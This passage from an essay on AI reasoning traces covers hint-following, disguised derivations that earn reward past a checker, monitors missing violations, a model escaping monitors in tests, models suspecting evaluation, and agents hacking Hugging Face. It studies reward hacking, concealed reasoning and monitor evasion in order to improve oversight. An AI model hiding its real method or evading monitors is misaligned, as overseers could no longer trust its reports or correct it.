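The researchers also used their measure to study the effect of a cue on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They gave the model 100 stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly, with and without a cue suggesting the opposite. The model agreed with the cue's verdict 37% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the cue was present. Even steps that mentioned the cue usually made no difference, because the verdict was already nearly certain.

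A low importance score does not prove that the model ignored a step. This measure lets the model keep reasoning after each cut, whereas Lanham and colleagues made it answer immediately. If a model always works out a logical expression correctly, its probability of reaching the correct answer is 1 at every point, so each step scores 0, even though the model may need to write those steps to get the answer. Du and colleagues discuss such cases and accept that a necessary step can score 0.

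### Comparing the text with internal signals

The tests so far examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine the numbers it computes in between, known as its hidden states or activations. Barez and colleagues describe work at Anthropic by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough lookup, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, with features that calculate the sum. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. In the trigonometry example, a similar analysis showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer of 4.

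Internal signals can also distinguish reasoning from recall. To name the birthplace of the author of *Hamlet*, one can first identify Shakespeare and then recall where he was born, or associate *Hamlet* directly with Stratford. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes research on such questions. When a model works through both steps, its hidden states represent the linking person or thing, but this representation is missing when the model takes a shortcut. A written trace that names Shakespeare would look the same whether or not the model took the shortcut.

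*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines corrupted steps with readings of hidden states to find where in a trace the steps have the most influence.

These methods come closest to observing what produced an answer, but tracing a full computation takes so much work that researchers have done it for only a few examples. An easier method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict behaviour from hidden states. Jia and Mu's first probe predicted how a model would respond to a corrupted step with 99.9% accuracy. When they replaced the labels from a keyword rule with better ones, accuracy fell to 75%, because the first probe had partly learned to recognise the kind of corruption. Pushing the hidden states in the direction the probe had found did not change the model's behaviour, and using eight directions changed it in only about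 a quarter of the cases where the model had followed a bad step. A probe can therefore find a signal that accompanies a behaviour without finding its cause.

### When the model needs the trace

Some researchers think the results with hints make traces look less useful than they are. The main statement of this view is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It suggests thinking of a trace primarily as a scratchpad for work the model can't do all at once, and only secondarily as a description of its reasoning. A model can absorb the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything, so it is unsurprising that the trace doesn't mention the hint. But if a hint takes several steps to decode, some of that work should appear in the trace.

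METR tested whether a model's trace reveals that it used a clue. The 131 clues varied in difficulty and included computer code and emails from which the model had to work out a number. The questions were mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. The answers were whole numbers and the questions were not multiple choice, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. Of the 21,272 responses in which the model needed a trace to decode the clue, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the decoding nor mentioned the clue.

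This result depends on what METR calls relaxed faithfulness. Suppose a clue says that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. In one trace METR invented, the model claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This trace is faithful under the relaxed definition because it shows the calculation, but unfaithful under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. The models were not reliably faithful under the strict definition, even on complex clues.

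METR also tested whether a reader could tell from the trace that the model had used a clue. The reader was OpenAI's o3, which was given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on clues simple enough to use without a trace, presumably because a trace that reaches a hard answer without solving the problem looks suspicious.

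The second figure matters when misconduct is rare. If 10 of 10,000 responses used a clue, the detector would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 380 that didn't. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them. Models that take a shortcut unprompted might write different traces.

Lanham and colleagues and Jia and Mu both found that traces affect answers most on tasks that are hard for the model, which fits METR's explanation. Jia and Mu are more pessimistic, arguing that on easy tasks the trace carries no useful signal, while on hard tasks a bad step leads to a bad answer before a monitor can intervene. The second concern applies to a system that acts as it writes. If a developer can read the trace before the model acts, models that depend on their traces are the easiest to monitor.

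### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

The two sides agree on more of the evidence than the titles of their papers suggest. METR repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result within the margin of error, so both accept that models often use simple hints that don't appear in their traces. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful trace need not include every internal computation, and they recommend continuing to use traces for monitoring and communication.

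Much of the remaining dispute is about how to classify omissions. Barez and colleagues count a trace as incomplete if it leaves out a critical cause, and a hint that decides the answer is such a cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that omitting a hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. METR's strict definition matches the first view, and its relaxed definition partly matches the second. More experiments would not settle this dispute, though they could show how often models meet each standard.

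Other disagreements are about facts. METR expects the most dangerous behaviour, such as planning covert sabotage, to be too complicated for models to carry out without the trace. Barez and colleagues worry about influences that need no planning, such as a misleading correlation in medical data or a bias learned from legal texts. Both may be right about their own examples, in which case a trace would be better evidence of planned sabotage than of a learned bias or misleading correlation. This matters in practice because Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning depend on traces to explain what a model is doing, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

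The favourable cases also may not last, because a task that requires a trace for one model may not require it for a more capable one. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their traces in most of the tasks studied. But the hardest tasks that models attempt have become much harder since then, so the share of important work that needs a trace could rise or fall.

### The trace as testimony

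Under the reasons theory, justification depends on the actor's actual reason for acting. A trace is testimony about that reason, and the tests serve as cross-examination. If a model switches to option C when a professor recommends it, then defends C with an argument about chemistry, the switch is evidence against its account. Barez and colleagues make a similar comparison, citing ulterior motives as a case in which logically correct steps have nothing to do with what led to the conclusion.

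A defendant testifies after the act, but a model writes its trace before the answer, and writing the trace may help produce the answer. If Dadson had written in a pocketbook, before he fired, that Waters had previous convictions and that he could therefore shoot, the note would have been better evidence of his reasons than the same claim made in court. METR's complex clues produce traces like that note. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is more like courtroom testimony, because Claude gave it when someone asked about a finished sum.

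Most of these tests also provide little evidence about right answers, which are the concern of the 16/64 example. Young's hints always pointed to a wrong option, so his disclosure rates measure how often models acknowledge hints that misled them. If a hint agrees with the answer a model would have given anyway, the answer does not change, so the test cannot detect whether the model relied on the hint. Young does cite Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern is general, traces are least likely to disclose what influenced the answer in cases like Dadson's, where the answer is right and the method is not.

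A legal theorist would also distinguish a cause from a reason. Gardner allows a person to act for any one of several undefeated reasons, and a model's answer may likewise have several sources. The model might calculate 30 cm and also read a note that gives the same figure. Removing either the calculation or the note would leave the answer unchanged, so a researcher who removed them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

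A trace can fully explain how a model wrote a program without showing whether the model wanted correct code or only a passing grade. People judging a model's aims therefore look for a pattern across many traces and actions. After OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' reasoning and messages in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, partly to infer what had motivated the agents.

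## What happens when the stated reasons are themselves rewarded

A process reward makes high-scoring traces more probable, and some AI researchers worry that this spoils the trace as evidence of a model's reasons. Their argument has three premises:

1. The reward depends on the text of the trace, not on what caused the answer.
2. Better reasoning raises the reward, and so does text that merely looks better to the grader.
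3. Training favours whichever of these is easier for the model to reach.

If better-looking text is easier to reach, the traces will improve while the reasoning behind the answers may not. But each premise has exceptions.

### When the argument fails

A grader who reads only the trace can't tell what caused the answer, but sometimes the text is part of the cause. A model that can do a long calculation only by writing it out needs to write correct figures, so rewarding correct figures also improves the calculation. METR's complex clues were tasks of this kind. Such cases may become rarer, however. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without a trace when the base model predicts text more accurately, and after some changes to the architecture.

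The appearance of the reasoning matters less when the grader reliably catches errors. The proof checker Lean, for example, rejects an invalid step however fluently the model words it. But even a strict grader will still reward valid steps that played no part in producing the answer.

For many tasks the grader is a language model, and a plausible trace may mislead it. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19% of the violations when it had only the actions, and 51% when it also had the full trace. OpenAI did not explain the result or give the number of records, so the result may not be typical. In other tests, traces helped monitors find problems that they missed with the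 actions alone.

There is also some evidence that it is hard for models to produce better-looking reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, describes a study in which researchers told models to shape their traces in particular ways, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10%. The same models did much better when the instructions applied to their final replies, with rates between about 38% and 69%.

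This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an instruction gives a model one chance to change its trace, while a reward can change the model over thousands of attempts. Models' difficulty in controlling their traces may also be temporary. The March study found that outcome training reduced this control by more than a factor of ten, but OpenAI reported in November that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it.

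Experiments have also shown that training pressure on traces can remove the signs of misconduct without removing the misconduct.

### Disguising the trick in the ten fractions

In the extended ten-fraction model, the developer rewards a right answer whose steps pass a checker. The checker catches the open trick half the time and wrongly rejects 10% of valid work. Suppose the model can also strike out the digits to get its answer and then write an acceptable derivation above it. The derivation is easy once the answer is known. For example, if 16/64 is 1/4, the common factor must be 64 divided by 4, which is 16. Suppose the checker rejects 5% of these derivations.

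| Method | Right answers | Share of those the checker rejects | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick, shown openly | 80% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Proper reduction | 70% | 10% | 0.63 |
| Trick, with a derivation added | 80% | 5% | 0.76 |

The disguised trick earns 0.13 more than proper reduction. Without a checker, the open trick earns only 0.10 more, so the checker increases the advantage of striking out digits, provided the model hides it.

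Suppose the model starts by using each method a third of the time. The average reward is then about 0.60, so the open trick becomes less common and the other two methods become more common. As the open trick disappears, the average rises above 0.63, and proper reduction starts to become less common too. Meanwhile, the developer's measurements all improve. Accuracy rises towards 80%, the checker approves up to 95% of the right answers, and the open strikes vanish from the traces.

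The disguise does a reader no harm on 16/64, because the answer is right and the derivation proves it. It becomes harmful when the model is given 36/64 and wrongly answers 3/4, or when someone relies on the model's traces to predict how it will handle new fractions.

Let $e$ be the share of right answers with disguised derivations that the checker rejects. With $q$, $p$ and $w$ as before, training favours proper reduction over the disguise when

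$$q(1-e) < p(1-w), \qquad \text{or} \qquad e > 1 - \frac{0.63}{0.8} \approx 0.21$$

The checker would have to catch the disguise about 21% of the time, instead of 5%, to reverse the order. The open trick had the same threshold, and a mediocre checker met it easily because the strike was visible, whereas a disguised derivation may contain no visible mistake.

Although the checker rejects 10% of honest derivations, a model trained against it could get the rejection rate for disguised derivations down to 5% by settling on wording that the checker rarely faults. If the disguised derivations instead look exactly like honest ones, the checker rejects both at the rate $w$, the factor $1-w$ cancels, and the condition becomes $q < p$, as it was with no checker. The disguise then earns 0.72, which is still more than the honest derivation earns. Making the checker stricter would lower both rewards in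 the same proportion. A checker that reads only the derivations needs some visible difference between the two kinds to catch 21% of the disguised ones while rejecting only 10% of the honest ones.

How soon the disguise takes over depends on how often the model produces it before training. If it appears in one attempt out of 100, only about 4% of groups of four include it, and a short training run may mostly strengthen proper reduction. So "easier to reach" refers to both how common a kind of text is at the start and how much reward it receives.

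### Leaving the trace ungraded

The simplest precaution is not to reward the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that an unrewarded trace may contain information that a model's outputs are "explicitly rewarded against displaying", such as an intention to misbehave.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a training run. Under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

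OpenAI has not always followed this rule. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders saw the traces in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the traces less informative, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. Not all developers follow the rule, either. DeepSeek, for instance, used a safety reward that judged both R1's trace and its reply.

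Keeping graders away from the trace doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's *monitorability* is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Astra has more control over its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

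A better-behaved model would also have less misbehaviour to detect, and OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors in tests that told it to try, so better behaviour doesn't fully explain the change. The company concludes that it needs ways to audit models that don't rely only on the trace. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as reporting a further decline in some tests of the next version.

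The causes are uncertain. OpenAI's earlier study *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, at the scale used at the time, did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. An outcome reward can still encourage misleading traces even when no one grades the traces. Exame reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers, although the reward was for the choice of answer.

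Leaving the trace ungraded also has drawbacks. With only an answer check, the model learns nothing from problems where every attempt fails, and the open trick becomes more common on the original ten fractions. Traces may also become hard to read, as R1-Zero's did. These drawbacks may be modest when good worked examples are available, since Uesato and colleagues found that in that case step labels reduced invalid reasoning no more than answer labels did.

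A developer can recover some of the benefit by asking for a derivation in the final reply and grading that, much as Shao and colleagues graded finished proofs. On the ten fractions, the disguised trick would still earn 0.76, but the trace might show the strike openly, because the model would gain nothing by hiding it there. The developer could then change the training problems. Adding 36/64 and 12/24 reversed the trend when there was no checker. Here it would leave the disguised trick just ahead, at 0.633 against 0.63, and adding another fraction, such as 14/42, would lower the trick's score to about 0.58.

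This arrangement is imperfect because the same model writes the trace and the reply, so habits rewarded in one may spread to the other. A developer who keeps retraining until the traces look clean also selects for clean-looking traces, though much less strongly than by rewarding each trace.

Developers can also use more computation to get a more informative trace. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The company calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

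### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

A developer can reward a reasoning trace for helping someone predict what the model will do next, rather than for looking right. Hase and Potts (2026) tested a method of this kind in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

In the main version, they add a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion, and the model writes a trace $r_o$ and an answer $y_o$. The model also answers the question without the cue, which gives $y_c$. A second language model, the simulator $g$, reads the original question $x_o$, the trace and the answer, and predicts how the model will answer the altered question $x_c$. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right:

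$$F = \mathbf{1}[\,g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\,]$$

If the trace fails, the model gets up to ten tries to rewrite it into a version that acknowledges the cue's influence and passes. Training then makes faithful traces more likely and unfaithful ones less likely. It doesn't discourage using the cue, so the model may go on deferring to the user as long as it discloses this in its trace.

One question came from a woman who had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion in passing but answered no on moral grounds, arguing that the act was minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would otherwise say yes, but would adjust its answer to match her view. Without her remark, the model did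 answer yes.

Hase and Potts measured the effect with the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that a monitor detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. They report an overall gain of 35 points. Across four sets of questions, the gains for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ranged from 31 to 48 points. On one set, about logical entailment, the monitor detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Telling a model to be faithful, or even describing the test to it, helped much less.

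The method worked on cues that the model had not seen in training, but other results were weaker. When the altered question was a more general variation, such as the same question about a different substance, prediction improved by only about two points. On two of the four sets, even that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better traces. The gain was also small for cues against an option, where the monitor's score rose from 53% to 57%. For cues in favour of an option, it rose from 34% to 72%. Training on cues did not help with general variations, and training on general variations did not help with cues. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points, though Hase and Potts suspect that an added reward for correct answers would prevent this.

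The same test would expose the disguised trick. Suppose the altered question replaces 16/64 with 36/64. If the trace openly strikes out the sixes, the simulator should predict 3/4. If the trace divides by a common factor, the simulator should predict 9/16. A model that strikes out digits on both questions will answer 3/4, which matches only the prediction from the open trace, so the disguised trace fails the test.

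The table adds this test to the ten-fraction model. An attempt now earns a reward only if its answer is right, it passes the checker, and the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer to one altered fraction. The calculation assumes that the model uses the same method both times and that the simulator correctly applies whatever method the trace shows.

| Method | No prediction test | Trick works on the altered fraction | Trick fails on the altered fraction |
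|---|---|---|---|
| Trick, shown openly | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Proper reduction | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Trick, with a derivation added | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |

Proper reduction loses reward because the model slips on 30% of the altered fractions, and the simulator can't predict these errors. If all the altered fractions resemble 166/664, where the trick works, the test makes matters worse because it penalises only proper reduction. Proper reduction earns more reward than the trick once the trick fails on at least 42% of the altered fractions, so the value of a prediction test depends on which variations the developer thinks to include.

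The test also shows only whether a model's stated reasons predict its answers, not whether they describe what caused them. A model might learn which remarks usually change its answers and say that they influenced it, without any access to the process that produced a particular answer. That would often be good enough for a developer, who mainly wants to know what the model will do. But the reasons theory depends on why a defendant actually acted, and the test doesn't establish the equivalent for a model. Hase and Potts leave open whether the training produces any deeper ability to introspect.

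Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a related reward that needs neither labels nor a monitor. It favours traces that carry information about the model's own output, and it improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become less useful. However, a derivation that leads to 1/4 is highly informative about the answer 1/4 even if the model found that answer by striking out the sixes, so information about a single output cannot by itself distinguish an honest derivation from a disguised trick.

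### Training for consistency across inputs

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a broader proposal in the position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. They argue that many faults are invisible when a developer judges one response at a time. For example, if a model agrees with one user who favours option A and another who favours option B, each answer may look sensible on its own. The fault shows only when someone compares the two.

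They therefore add a score for pairs of responses to the usual training objective. If $J(\theta)$ is the usual objective, one version maximises

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is 0 if the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to related prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ are consistent and −1 if they are not, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. For the doughnut question, the two prompts would differ only in the user's stated opinion, and consistency would require the same verdict on both. Hase and Potts's method teaches the model to admit its deference, while this one teaches it not to defer.

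Pres and colleagues also apply the idea to a model's descriptions of itself. If a description doesn't match the model's behaviour, training can change either one. Suppose a model writes that it divides by the common factor, but reduces 36/64 to 3/4 by striking out the sixes. A developer could train it to report that it strikes out the sixes, which would make the trace more faithful, or to answer 9/16, which would make the description true.

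A model can be consistently wrong, for example by striking out shared digits in every fraction or by answering 1/4 to everything. Pres and colleagues keep the usual objective partly to prevent trivial solutions like the second. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. They are arguing for a research programme, so they don't establish how well one general method would handle all these faults.

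### Inferring reasons from conduct

A developer can also ignore the reasoning trace and look for a pattern in the answers. The trick of cancelling the shared digit correctly reduces 16/64 to 1/4, but it turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. The answer to 13/39 is therefore evidence of which method the model used.

Suppose a developer initially considers the two methods equally likely, and the model then gets all eight of the fractions on which the trick works right. The trick always achieves this, while proper reduction, with its 70% success rate, does so with probability $0.7^8$, or about 6%. The probability that the model is using the trick is now

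$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.7^8} \approx 0.95$$

A perfect score on these eight fractions is therefore evidence against proper reduction. If the model next answers 1/3 for 13/39, it can't have used the trick on that fraction. If it answers 1/9, it almost certainly did, because few division mistakes would produce that number.

People infer motives in much the same way. Alex might have run the red light to help Betty or to protect his upholstery. If he waits at the lights on another night, when she is just as ill but isn't about to vomit, protecting the upholstery becomes the better explanation. Ward and colleagues' test of intention has the same structure. An agent's supposed goal is tested by considering whether it would still act if it were going to get that goal anyway.

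This approach is less likely to reward disguise. A model can't earn credit on 13/39 by describing a better method, since only the right answer counts. If the developer adds such fractions to training, the reward is an ordinary outcome reward on a broader set of problems, and the model has to change what it does to raise it. The developer then needs new fractions for testing, because the model may have just memorized the answers to the old ones.

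However, the inference from one fraction to another can fail. A model that reduces 13/39 properly would pass the second test while still using the trick on 16/64. The developer must also suspect a particular trick to choose a fraction on which it fails. This is easy with digit-striking, but much harder with a medical model that has learned an unknown misleading correlation. Some aims, such as writing correct code and passing tests that contain no faults, may lead to the same conduct in every case a developer can safely arrange.

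Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Exame reports on a November 2026 OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they might be under evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes of real use studied. These figures count only written suspicions, so they could understate how often a model taking a test treats it as one.
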